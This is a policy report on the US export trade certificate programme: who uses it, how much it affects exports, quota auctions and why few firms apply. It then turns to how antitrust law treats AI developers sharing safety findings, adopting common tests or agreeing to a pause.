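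By 2005 farming and food had become the largest identifiable group, with 30 of the 79 holders. The Joint Export Trade Alliance mentions growers of apples, pears, cherries, almonds, pistachios, kiwifruit and ginseng, among others. Fish exporters also take part, including the United States Surimi Commission, whose product is the fish paste used in imitation crab.

Small manufacturers generally join through a trade association. The Wood Machinery Manufacturers of America, the Outdoor Power Equipment Institute and the National Tooling and Machining Association have all used the programme. Shippers' associations combine their members' cargo to negotiate lower freight rates, so members may cooperate on transport without agreeing on what to charge customers. Some holders are affiliated with states, counties or port authorities, and others are single companies. The International Trade Administration's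 *Sample Certificates* includes one manufacturer's certificate that covers no other members.

Some holders have used their certificates for purposes well beyond joint selling. Sullivan reported that Northwest Fruit Exporters used its certificate to coordinate members' response to trade cases abroad, in which a foreign government decides whether to put extra duties or other limits on imports. Competing exporters may need a common strategy for these cases.

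Most of the 13 organisations in Commerce's list of notices for 2008 were small trading companies or other individual firms, such as Artalex Global and Redberri Global Corporation. Only three were clearly associations. But a one-person trading company and an association with 71 members each count as one certificate, so associations probably account for most of the covered firms even in years when individual companies file most of the new applications.

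Sullivan told the Antitrust Modernization Commission that the "vast majority" of covered companies were small or medium-sized. He overstated his case when he added that large companies in concentrated markets would not pass the review, since the four chlorine and caustic soda producers had passed it in 1985. According to the International Trade Administration, the Aerospace Industries Association has had a certificate since April 1992, so the programme also reaches industries very different from fruit growing and small workshops.

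### How much covered firms export

Exports through the programme were very small at first. Forty holders filed annual reports in the year before Mendelowitz testified. Two had gone out of business and 14 were still getting organised. The other 24 reported about $60 million in export sales, 69 percent of it from the three largest firms.

By the early 2000s the figure exceeded $10 billion a year. The percentages are calculated from the following data, which Commerce supplied to the Commission in *Data on Total U.S. Exports and U.S. Exports Directly Attributable to Certificates*.

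| | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports by covered firms | $12.7 billion | $14.3 billion | $11.3 billion |
| Exports by small and medium-sized firms | $182.0 billion | $158.5 billion | $171.5 billion |
| Total US exports | $731.0 billion | $693.3 billion | $723.7 billion |
| Covered firms as a share of total exports | 1.7% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Covered firms compared with small and medium-sized firms | 7.0% | 9.0% | 6.6% |

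Commerce preferred the comparison with small and medium-sized firms because most covered companies are that size. But this comparison may overstate the programme's importance, because a few large members could account for much of the $11.3 billion, and their sales would not be part of the $171.5 billion. The total for all US exports also appears to include only goods, although certificates can cover services.

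The exporters' coalition put covered exports in 2003 at about $15 billion, a third more than Commerce later reported for the same year. It added exports under the Webb-Pomerene Act and called the total roughly $20 billion a year in "added export trade". That treats every covered sale as one that would not have happened otherwise. Commerce now claims on its web page more than $20 billion a year for the certificates alone, but doesn't cite a source or say which year the figure covers.

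Members of the Commission wanted to know how much of this trade the certificates had caused. One of them, Bobby Burchfield, asked whether the programme had increased exports or had merely been a "comfort blanket" for companies that were exporting anyway. Commerce replied that it could not give a figure because nobody knew what the same firms would have exported without certificates.

Between 2001 and 2002, exports by covered firms rose by 13 percent while total exports fell by 5 percent. The next year, covered exports fell by 21 percent while the total rose by 4 percent. These changes are weak evidence of what certificates do, because a good harvest, a change in the dollar or a single large exporter joining an association could move the covered total.

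A better test would compare the change in members' exports after they joined with the change over the same period at similar firms that stayed out. Commerce had some of the necessary data from applications and annual reports, but it would also have needed sales figures from the outside firms. The comparison would still overstate the programme's effect if firms tended to join when they were already planning to export more.

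Commerce cited letters from certificate holders as "substantial empirical evidence". Fruit growers, surimi producers, shippers and machinery makers wrote that losing the programme would endanger their exports. The letters show that some users valued their certificates, but the writers were defending a benefit that the Commission might have recommended abolishing.

GAO's interviews from the 1980s are more informative, though few and early. Of 23 holders, 13 gave a definite answer on whether their trade had grown as much as they expected, and only two of them said it had. When GAO went back to 18 of the holders several months later, six reported higher exports than the year before, ten lower and two no change. Most of the firms that had reported sales, or their members, were already exporting before they got a certificate. These results don't rule out a benefit, since exports might have fallen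 further without the programme, but they give no sign of a large one.

### Dividing tariff-rate quotas

A few holders, including the rice association, have certificates mainly so that competitors can divide a tariff-rate quota when a trade agreement leaves the allocation to American exporters. Exports above the quota face a much higher tariff, so a share of the quota is valuable.

The certificate holder typically auctions the quota. A right to ship within the quota is worth at most the tariff it saves. In 2012, Colombia charged an 80 percent tariff on American rice outside the quota. On rice priced at $500 a ton, that tariff would have been $400, so an exporter could have paid up to $400 a ton for a quota right without losing money compared with paying the tariff.

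After the 2005 hearing, Commerce reported that three certificates were being used in this way:

- one for rice to the European Union, covering more than 38,500 metric tons of milled and semi-milled rice and more than 7,500 tons of brown rice;
- one for high fructose corn syrup to Mexico, covering 250,000 tons;
- one for chicken leg quarters to certain countries in a trade agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic, covering more than 21,500 tons.

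Commerce would not reveal the value of these exports because, with only three certificates, even a combined figure would have made it too easy to work out an individual holder's confidential sales.

Two more followed in 2012, after a trade agreement with Colombia. The International Trade Administration issued one to Colombia Poultry Export Quota in August, and COL-RICE received the other, for rice. Each company has a Colombian producers' federation and American industry groups as members. The two countries' rice industries split the auction proceeds evenly and spend them on rice research, according to the USDA Foreign Agricultural Service's *Colombia Rice TRQ Unfilled for the First Time*. Buyers took the entire rice quota in each of the first three years, as it grew from 79,000 tons in 2012 to 86,270 tons in 2014.

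Exporters compete with each other in such auctions for the right to ship. In 2026 the Association for the Administration of Rice Quotas invited independent bids for 7,153 tons of milled rice that could enter the European Union duty-free in January 2027. According to its notice in the Journal of Commerce's *Classifieds & Marketplace*, any person or company based or incorporated in the United States could bid, with a minimum bid of 18 tons at $15 a ton. A small exporter can therefore take part without joining the association.

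Notices in the Journal of Commerce show that the two Colombian associations were also inviting bids in 2026, so at least three quota schemes were still running. It is unclear whether the corn syrup and Central American chicken certificates remain in force. Even if they do, the five quota schemes would account for only about 7 percent of certificate holders, assuming there are still about 70.

Commerce had a stronger argument for the certificates' effect on these quotas than for their effect on exports in general. The agreement with Central America specifically provided for certificates, and Commerce warned that the quotas would be "in jeopardy" without them. The governments could have allocated the quotas in other ways, such as selling the rights directly or admitting shipments in order of arrival, but that would have meant replacing an arrangement exporters already used.

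Colombia's ordinary tariff on American rice is due to reach zero by 2030, which will leave COL-RICE with nothing to auction. As the tariff falls, exporters have less reason to pay for a place in the quota, which has already gone unfilled for the first time.

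## Why so few exporters apply

In 1992 Waller published an article titled *The Failure of the Export Trading Company Program*. Officials, exporters and critics have offered at least six explanations for the low number of certificates. Nobody seems to have surveyed firms that considered applying and decided against it, so the best available test is to check whether each explanation fits the firms that did apply.

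### Little risk to insure

Title IV of the 1982 Act, the FTAIA, gave every exporter part of what a certificate offers without requiring an application. The Sherman Act now reaches export conduct only if the conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on commerce within the United States, on imports, or on another party's exports from the United States. That effect must also give rise to an antitrust claim. If the only effect is on another party's exports, the Sherman Act covers only injury to export business in the United States.

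Suppose the chemical makers' Brazilian order takes 2 percent of their output and American prices don't move. Their joint price then hurts only the Brazilian buyer, and the Sherman Act does not apply, with or without a certificate. If the order took a third of their output and American customers had nowhere else to buy, the Act could apply, but officials would probably refuse a certificate because of the same effect on American customers. A certificate is therefore most useful between these extremes, where exporters can't tell how a court would judge the effect.

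The FTAIA is only a partial substitute. It limits the Sherman Act and the FTC Act but not state antitrust law, and an exporter who relies on it gets a ruling only after somebody sues. The Joint Export Trade Alliance argued in 2005 that the test was still unsettled, citing *Empagran*, in which foreign buyers sued in American courts over a worldwide vitamin cartel. But the coalition also wrote that the arrangements its members wanted to protect "ought never to be reachable under the FTAIA".

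At the Antitrust Modernization Commission's 2005 hearing, commissioner Debra Valentine, a former federal antitrust enforcer, told Sullivan, Commerce's general counsel, that exporters did not need the programme if it worked as he described. Another commissioner, Donald Kempf, said that Commerce's paper had convinced him the programme was unnecessary, while the programme's opponents had persuaded him it did no harm.

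If low antitrust risk is the main reason so few exporters apply, firms with small market shares should see little need to apply, and evidence from the 1980s suggests that many did not. The director of a federation of at least 800 small export companies told GAO that most of them were too specialised and too small to worry about antitrust law. Many applicants also withdrew because they had no antitrust issue, since they did not handle competing products or did not want to fix export prices or divide markets.

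The firms that did apply fit this explanation less well. More than half of the early certificates mainly covered agreements with suppliers or distributors, which seldom break antitrust law. Yet when GAO interviewed 23 small certificate holders, 19 said they had antitrust concerns. Some probably overestimated their risk. Commissioner Burchfield gave the example of a small apple grower who misunderstands what the law prohibits. An exporter's decision to apply may therefore depend more on perceived antitrust risk than on actual risk.

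### Registration under the Webb-Pomerene Act

An association that exports goods can instead register with the FTC under the 1918 Act, without market data or a government review. This simpler route explains little of the shortage of certificate applicants, because few exporters use it either. The Joint Export Trade Alliance counted about 100 export organisations under the two laws in 2005, of which 79 held certificates, leaving roughly 20 registered associations. If all of those had chosen certificates, there would still have been only about 100 certificate holders.

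Registration under the 1918 Act also offers less than a certificate. Ryan thought the Act's exemption only wrote an early version of the effects test into law. If he was right, an exporter already protected by the FTAIA gains little from registering. The 1918 Act may have drawn away a few commodity producers, but not enough to explain the low number of certificates.

### What an application costs

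Commerce charges no fee. In 2024 the International Trade Administration's *Supporting Statement* for the application form estimated that an application takes 32 hours and an annual report takes two. The agency invited public comment on the form and its burden and received none. The lack of comments is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because firms deterred by the paperwork would have had little reason to comment.

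The 32-hour estimate looks low for a large group. For Northwest Fruit Exporters, which has 71 members, it would allow 27 minutes per member, even with no time spent on the group's own answers. According to the agency's guidelines, applicants may also have to answer further questions after filing about contracts, suppliers and customers, and they negotiate the certificate's wording with officials. Many would presumably want a lawyer for this, and perhaps an economist.

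Jonathan Jacobson, an antitrust lawyer on the Commission, doubted that the benefit was worth even a modest cost. He put the chance of having to defend a lawsuit at 1 in 200 and said that a certificate cost about as much as that risk. He gave no dollar figures, but his comparison is plausible. With the $3 million legal bill from the earlier example, a 1-in-200 chance of a suit has an expected cost of $15,000, and a lawyer charging $500 an hour would bill $16,000 for 32 hours.

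A certificate could still be worth the money for a small manufacturer, which might not survive a $3 million legal bill and so could reasonably pay more than $15,000 to avoid the risk. Members of an association can also share the cost. On the lower 2005 count, certificates covered an average of 38 firms, so each firm's share of $16,000 would be about $420. This may be partly why most covered firms joined through associations.

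Sullivan compared the certificate with another alternative, a law firm's written opinion that the plan is legal. Such an opinion can cost a small exporter a lot and does not bind a court. A certificate is cheap by comparison, but an exporter that sees no legal risk will not seek either one.

The effect of disclosure is harder to measure. Applicants must reveal their sales, markets and business plans to the Antitrust Division, which can prosecute them. Confidentiality rules only limit who else sees this information. Commerce told GAO that companies may want to know the benefits are worth handing over proprietary data. Large producers in concentrated industries have the most to lose from an antitrust inquiry, and they do seem to be rare among applicants. Fear of disclosure may be the reason, but officials are also more likely to turn these firms down, so their rarity does not show which reason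 matters more.

Applicants may also expect resistance from the Justice Department. The Joint Export Trade Alliance complained that Justice had at times blocked certificates based on conjecture about demand. Justice worried that exporters might gain by sending goods abroad to make them scarce at home. Suppose a group cuts its American sales by 5 percent and the American price rises by 10 percent because buyers have few alternatives. Its American revenue rises by 4.5 percent (0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045), and it can still sell the diverted goods abroad.

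The coalition wanted Congress to require evidence that such conditions existed and to make the government collect it. It did not name any certificate that Justice had blocked. The Act requires the applicant to show that its plan meets the standards, so Justice may simply have been applying the law. Still, an exporter cannot easily measure how foreign demand responds to price, and a group that expected to be asked about this might decide not to apply.

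### Protection that stops short of immunity

Certificate holders still face risk from private suits and foreign law. Many early holders had little antitrust risk, so they had little to gain from a certificate's protection. If they had shared Abbott's view that a certificate increases antitrust exposure, they should not have applied. Either they did not share that view or they wanted the certificate for another reason.

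Commerce told GAO that many other firms would probably apply once a few major companies had certificates and the process looked worthwhile. The long lawsuit over the chlorine and caustic soda producers' certificate is unlikely to have encouraged them.

Foreign law has probably become a bigger drawback. Sullivan told the Commission that the number of countries with antitrust laws had grown from 25 to more than 100 in fifteen years. Valentine suggested that exporters might really need advice on foreign antitrust law. The decline in the number of certificate holders since 2005 is consistent with her view, but it is small and could have many causes.

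### Weak demand for joint exporting

Exporters have no use for a certificate if they don't want to work together or have nothing they can sell abroad at a competitive price. In the mid-1980s a strong dollar made American goods expensive for foreign buyers. Three of the 23 holders GAO interviewed blamed the dollar for their lack of export business, and five said it had severely hurt them. Only one said economic conditions had made no difference, and it sold a unique product. Many had turned to or were considering importing or countertrade, in which the seller accepts goods as payment. In GAO's follow-up interviews, holders still named the dollar as their main problem and had trouble getting financing, according to Mendelowitz.

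GAO chose the 23 companies by judgement, not at random, and each already had a certificate. Their answers help explain why certificate holders exported so little, but not why other firms never applied.

The Act also let banks invest in export trading companies. A Senate report had suggested that banks' investments in these companies and loans to them might reach $1 billion within five years. Three years after the Act became law, the authorised investment was $84 million. GAO visited eight of the bank-owned companies. Within months of the visits, one bank had sold its company to the managers, another had cut its staff from about 40 to four, and a third had decided to close.

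These companies struggled for reasons that had little to do with antitrust law. Representatives of one traveled to Europe and found that good American products cost over a third more than the market price. Another company said many American manufacturers did not look beyond the home market, and yet another said they saw no need for a middleman. *Export trading companies*, a review in the Journal of Global Marketing, says small and medium-sized firms, export management companies and banks responded unenthusiastically.

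The comparison suggests that Congress overestimated the demand for export trading companies in general. The comparison is imperfect, because the banks also complained about the Federal Reserve's restrictions on their trading companies. For example, half of a company's revenue had to come from exporting, and trade between two foreign countries did not count towards that half.

### Staff and promotion

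Commerce promoted the programme ambitiously at first. Its new office took part in 49 conferences around the country, published a guidebook, and compiled a directory to help manufacturers find exporters. In fiscal 1986 the office had 17 authorised staff and a budget of $746,000, or about $2.1 million in 2024 dollars. By 2005 the programme had three part-time professionals and one full-time administrator. In 2024 the International Trade Administration estimated that the programme cost about $100,000 a year, nearly all of it for salaries.

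These figures overstate the fall, because the 1986 budget also paid for promoting export trading companies in general, while the 2024 estimate covers only the certificate programme. Still, the office has $10,000 a year for everything except salaries, so it cannot do much advertising.

Promotion should matter most for exporters who wrongly believe that antitrust law forbids them to cooperate, because those who have never heard of the FTAIA have probably never heard of certificates either. Commerce had no data on whether its early promotional campaign led anyone to form a trading company. At the 2005 hearing, commissioner Sanford Litvack recalled a prediction that the Act would create 100,000 jobs. Sullivan said that it had created about two and a half at the Commerce Department.

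### What holders say they gain

A programme with few certificates could still be valuable if each one made a lot of trade possible. The U.S. Department of Commerce published comments from holders who believed theirs had. The Association for Manufacturing Technology said its members could never have made their winning joint bid to supply new machinery to a Chinese aircraft plant without its certificate. The U.S. Shippers Association doubted that it could have obtained the same ocean freight rates without one. The Outdoor Power Equipment Institute used its certificate mainly in work on international product standards, because the certificate reassured companies that American officials had approved their cooperation.

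Commerce selected these comments, and the holders wanted the programme to continue. The joint bid is the most persuasive example because it concerns a specific sale. But the FTAIA might have protected the bid anyway, in which case the certificate only gave the members confidence.

Over half of the certificate holders who answered GAO's question named benefits other than antitrust protection, such as publicity and credibility. One official called the certificate a Commerce "seal of approval", and several said it made it easier to deal with suppliers and others. China Trade Development, a Chicago company that sold industrial pumps and valves, said Chinese purchasing agents often feared that buying from a small foreign supplier would be a mistake. Official recognition could reassure them. This benefit may explain why so many firms with little antitrust risk applied.

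Certificates may also prevent lawsuits. Sullivan said no antitrust challenge to certified conduct had ever succeeded. Commissioner Stephen Cannon suggested that single damages and the risk of paying the defendant's legal fees might deter plaintiffs. Sullivan did not disagree, but mainly credited the government's review of each plan. Nobody can count the suits that plaintiffs decided not to bring, so there is no way to tell from the record whether certificates deter them.

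Exporters that never apply may also benefit. A lawyer can use the public guidelines and certificates to design a similar venture and advise the client that officials have approved such plans before. The client gets no legal protection but avoids the paperwork and disclosure. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

### Cartel critics and the 2007 report

Critics think that programmes like this one give cartels official cover. Litvack read the Commission a passage from a 1991 paper by Paul Victor. Victor wrote that studies by the Justice Department, the FTC and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had found that export cartels mainly helped large firms, encouraged anti-competitive practices at home and created trade barriers. Sullivan replied that he had never seen such a study.

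Kempf asked whether six of the ten largest American corporations could use a certificate to raise prices in Bolivia or Bulgaria. Sullivan agreed that they could if the arrangement had no effect in the United States, though foreign antitrust law would still apply. Valentine worried that when American prosecutors asked other countries for help against cartels that harmed American consumers, those countries could ask for the same help against American exporters.

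Certificates don't seem to serve mainly cartels. Cartels are most likely among large producers of uniform goods who together control much of the supply, and only a few certificate holders come close to that description. One was the Corn Refiners Association, which held the certificate for corn syrup exports to Mexico and included every American producer of high fructose corn syrup. Most members of other groups are small. A secret cartel would also gain little from a programme that publishes its members' names. The Joint Export Trade Alliance said in 2005 that no certificate holder or registered association had been involved in the major international cartel prosecutions of recent years.

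Research on export associations has dealt more with their effects and legal treatment than with why firms join. Golden and Kolb cite a 1967 FTC staff review which concluded that Webb-Pomerene associations had played only a minor role in expanding exports over fifty years. In 2004 the economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow surveyed the law in 56 jurisdictions. The coalition cited their survey in its own defence, saying that 40 of the 56 did not restrict their exporters' joint conduct abroad, some because of an explicit exemption and others because their laws did not reach it. Levenstein and Suslow warned that the second approach might be worse if nobody reported or supervised the arrangements. The certificate programme at least makes the arrangements it covers public.

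The Antitrust Modernization Commission was sceptical of exemptions in general, and its *Report and Recommendations* (2007) called special treatment for particular industries "unnecessary". The Commission advised Congress to grant immunity rarely, if ever, and only on compelling evidence either that competition could not achieve an important social goal or that a market failure required regulation instead. Four of the 12 commissioners called for repealing the Export Trading Company Act and three other exemptions, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Scrap McCarran, Commission Urges* (2007). A formal recommendation needed seven votes.

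A former commissioner later said at a Department of Justice event that the Commission had found that consumers and the American economy generally bear the harm from exemptions. This general argument fits export certificates poorly, because foreign buyers are the most likely to pay more. The commissioners' narrower argument, that exporters with harmless plans do not need protection, is stronger and also helps explain why few of them apply.

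### Which explanations fit best

The pace of new certificates tests several explanations. The annual rates below for the 1980s come from GAO's counts, and the last row uses the average that Commerce gave the Commission.

| Period | New certificates a year | The dollar | Programme staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1983 to October 1985 | About 29 | Very strong, with a peak in early 1985 | Large office, national campaign |
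| October 1985 to June 1986 | About 7 | Falling | 17 authorised staff |
| Around 2005 | 6 or 7 | Far below its 1985 peak | Three part-time professionals and one administrator |

The middle row covers only five certificates, so its rate is rough. Even so, the strong dollar cannot be the main long-term cause, because the pace of new certificates did not recover after the dollar fell a long way. GAO had expected more exporters to use the Act once economic conditions improved. Weak promotion does not explain the early drop either, since the office was still large at the time. By 2005 a much smaller staff was issuing new certificates at about the same rate. More advertising might have brought in some exporters, but probably not thousands.

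The pattern looks more like the result of a small pool of interested exporters, many of whom applied as soon as they could. The litigation over the chlorine and caustic soda certificate might also explain the early drop, but it would not easily explain why the pace was still so low almost twenty years later.

The best-supported explanation is that most exporters saw too little antitrust risk to justify even modest paperwork and disclosure. The burden matters mainly because the expected benefit is small, since a firm that feared a ruinous lawsuit would hardly be put off by 32 hours of work, or even several times that.

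Low antitrust risk and weak demand for joint exporting are harder to tell apart as explanations. Neither a firm that cooperates safely without a certificate nor one that doesn't want to cooperate appears in Commerce's files. Golden and Kolb wrote in 1983 that consortia working outside the United States, presumably with legal advice, already did most joint American exporting. If so, at least some firms wanted to cooperate and did so without official approval. But Golden and Kolb gave no figures, and nobody appears to have counted such ventures since the Act became law.

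## What AI developers want to agree on and what antitrust law makes of it

Exporters often faced little antitrust risk because the customers who might pay more were abroad. The leading AI developers sell to Americans, so an agreement to hold back a model affects customers whom the Sherman Act protects. The risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Warning a rival about a security flaw is fairly safe, but a joint pause in development could be illegal whatever its benefits.

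### Sharing findings about dangers

A developer may discover a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules, that also works on its rivals' models. It may find that a new model can help someone build a weapon. It may also suspect distillation, in which another lab trains its own model on the answers of the developer's model. Each company sees only the accounts that query its own models, so the evidence of distillation is scattered across companies. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists account details, network origins and patterns of behaviour among the clues that companies could usefully compare.

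A court would probably judge exchanges of safety information under the rule of reason, because the developers are not agreeing to limit what they sell. It would consider what the information reveals about the sender's business. A description of a jailbreak reveals little, but a warning that a model due in March has failed a weapons test also discloses the launch date, and a rival that knows the date has less need to hurry its own release.

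Officials have been lenient about sharing security information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, and in 2015 Congress exempted such sharing from antitrust law in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. But the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, notes that the 2014 statement focuses on technical data such as threat signatures and IP addresses. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, describes a wider range of information worth sharing, including jailbreaks and attempts to corrupt training data. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, the legal researcher Felstead (2026) sees some merit in the argument that the 2015 Act already covers safety research shared between labs, but he still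 wants Congress to say so.

Sharing a model carries more antitrust risk than sharing a finding. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Google, Microsoft, Apple and other companies a preview of its Mythos model so they could look for security holes in their own software. The Competitive Enterprise Institute cites a warning that this coalition might violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. Companies outside such a group could complain that their competitors had a head start.

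### Common tests and release conditions

Developers could also agree to test their models in the same way. Competitors in many industries set technical standards together, and courts usually judge such agreements under the rule of reason. A common test restricts very little if each company remains free to release its model whatever the result.

The risk rises if the companies promise not to release a model that fails the test, because they are agreeing to keep products off the market. It rises further if they refuse to deal with developers that reject the test, because a court could treat that refusal as a boycott.

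AI developers may not be able to defend an agreement in court by arguing that it improves safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety benefits against competitive harm.

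Developers would therefore do better to argue that a common test helps competition, for example by letting customers compare how reliably models behave. This argument is weaker for tests of the most serious dangers, because a customer choosing an office assistant gains little from knowing whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen.

*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, suggests a possible way around the problem, in which a professional body for AI, comparable to the American Medical Association, would forbid its members to build unsafe systems. Some Supreme Court opinions have applied the rule of reason to professional standards that would otherwise have been illegal per se. To qualify for this more lenient review, a standard must not directly affect price or output, and it must correct a market failure, such as clients knowing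 less than the professionals they hire. The condition on output looks hardest to meet, since a ban on building certain systems keeps them off the market. The paper claims only that there is a respectable argument for applying the rule of reason, and does not predict that the standard would survive.

Even cooperation with the government can involve developers agreeing on conditions for release. A 2026 executive order called for a voluntary government review of new frontier models in the 30 days before release. Suppose three companies are willing to give officials 90 days, but none wants to release two months later than the others. They would have to agree that all three will wait. Just Security's article argues that antitrust fears would probably stop them, even though the public might benefit.

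### A verified slowdown or pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described the most developed pause scheme in 2023. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They investigate the danger and resume once they have met set safety thresholds. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, compares the antitrust risk of three versions:

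- Each company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. The risk is low, because section 1 requires an agreement.
- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still halts another company's work.
- The companies sign a pausing agreement with each other. A court could treat this as a plain agreement to restrict output, which is illegal per se.

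The auditor gives the companies limited protection, because courts sometimes infer an agreement among competitors from parallel contracts with the same middleman, especially if no company would have signed without the others.

In 2026 Anthropic said that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. To make a pause credible, it wanted labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with rules on what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would decide. Felstead points out that commitments, notification, verification and penalties are also what a plaintiff would use to prove an agreement. A vague understanding would be harder to prove, but the companies would have little reason to trust it.

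If a court did apply the rule of reason, the companies would again face the engineers' case. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who were not party to any transaction. That distinction is doubtful because the engineers also claimed to protect the public, but the scale of the danger might still sway a judge.

OpenAI's charter already contains a promise of this kind. If a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but it would presumably need the rival's consent to assist, and Felstead warns in a March article that the arrangement could then become an illegal restriction of output.

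The subscribers' lawsuit over the alleged slowdown pact raises the question of what counts as an agreement. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly responded in agreement the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued in federal court in northern California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that the exchange was itself an illegal agreement and would make their subscriptions less valuable, as Huamani reports.

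The defendants can reply that publicly supporting an idea does not commit anyone to a date or a limit. The subscribers may also struggle to prove their losses, since they would have to show what better models they would otherwise have had. But the companies faced a class action even without a signed contract, and a more specific plan would give plaintiffs a better case. The subscribers do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

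### How much the law deters cooperation

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in what they called a first-of-its-kind exercise. They used only public models, and Felstead suggests that they may have feared more scrutiny if they included unreleased ones. They could equally have wanted to protect trade secrets, so the exercise is better evidence that developers can do some joint testing than that the law stops them from doing more.

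In 2023 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination antitrust law permits. *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Congress in September 2026 to clarify whether a coordinated slowdown could break that law. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said the company saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work on shared safety assurances. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI thinks the law allows some cooperation but perhaps not a joint slowdown.

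The most specific evidence comes from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. In testimony quoted by Just Security, he said that members had been conservative even in discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it at all. Distillation was a threat that all the members wanted to stop.

Other evidence is harder to check. Employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers for the lack of cooperation, but only off the record. The Just Security article's writers also have a stake, since they drafted a legislative proposal in 2025 and their organisation, the Law Reform Institute, advised the sponsors of the current bill. They acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

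Antitrust law probably deters some useful exchanges, mainly because a company's lawyers have to review each one. A researcher who wants to warn a counterpart about a new jailbreak may not think the warning is worth weeks of legal questions. It is much less clear that the companies would have paused if the law had allowed it, because each would still have needed to trust that the others had stopped.

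### The case that existing law is enough

Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests, and points to several existing routes with different degrees of protection and oversight.

Most of the experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted also opposed an exemption, and the most common view was that agency guidance would be useful. One thought that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under current law. Another warned that industries have a long history of using safety as an excuse for anti-competitive standards. A third wanted the government to regulate frontier models directly, because developers had shown they could not be relied on to make them safe. Only one was clearly willing to accept an exemption, and that expert would also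 have accepted guidance.

Officials have been more suspicious. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, objected that AI companies were asking for regulations that would keep out new competitors and for permission to cooperate with existing ones. He was giving a personal opinion (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360 reported that the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", and Senator Josh Hawley ruled out any exemption for them. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) calls the request a "ruse".

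Ferguson's objection applies mainly to a slowdown, which could protect the leaders' position while smaller developers waited or faced costly new rules. It is much weaker against an exchange of jailbreaks. The view that existing law is enough is also most convincing for such an exchange. To extend that view to a binding pause, its supporters have to show that a court would either apply the rule of reason or accept safety as a justification, and neither is likely enough for a cautious company to rely on.

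### Routes open today

A company can describe a proposed agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge the agreement. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. These answers often take months, which could be acceptable for a standing agreement on common tests but is too slow for dealing with a security flaw that attackers could exploit tomorrow.

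A favourable letter also does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so the subscribers who sued in September could have done so even if the department had approved of the slowdown. The department might decline to give a clear answer. A senior American official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

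The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection against private suits by requiring courts to judge qualifying joint research ventures under the rule of reason. Ventures that notify the Justice Department and the FTC also face only single damages, without needing prior approval. In the earlier example of a $10 million loss and $3 million in legal costs on each side, single damages alone would raise a plaintiff's break-even chance of winning from 9 percent to 23 percent (3 / (10 + 3) = 0.23).

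Joint testing could qualify, since the Act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. But companies need to form a formal venture and file a notification for it, which rarely suits researchers who want to compare findings at short notice. The Act also excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect an agreement to pause development.

Companies also used to have general guidance. The agencies' *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, issued in 2000, explained how officials would analyse joint projects and described "safety zones" for those unlikely to do harm. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew the guidelines as outdated, partly because they did not address technologies such as AI. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against withdrawal. His vote is consistent with his later remarks, because guidance,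 unlike an exemption, explains the law without changing it.

In February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines. RAND, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and several others asked them to cover AI safety or security. The agencies had issued no such guidance by that August, when Just Security published its article. The Chamber's experts were still calling for guidance in November, and the inquiry does not appear to have produced replacement guidelines.

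### Proposals for new protection

The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants the new guidelines to include safe harbours, descriptions of conduct that the agencies would not challenge. These would cover cybersecurity and safety problems such as models that drift from their intended behaviour. They would exclude agreements on prices, output or customers, and any exchange of sensitive information that the project did not need. They would probably not cover a pause, because it restricts output.

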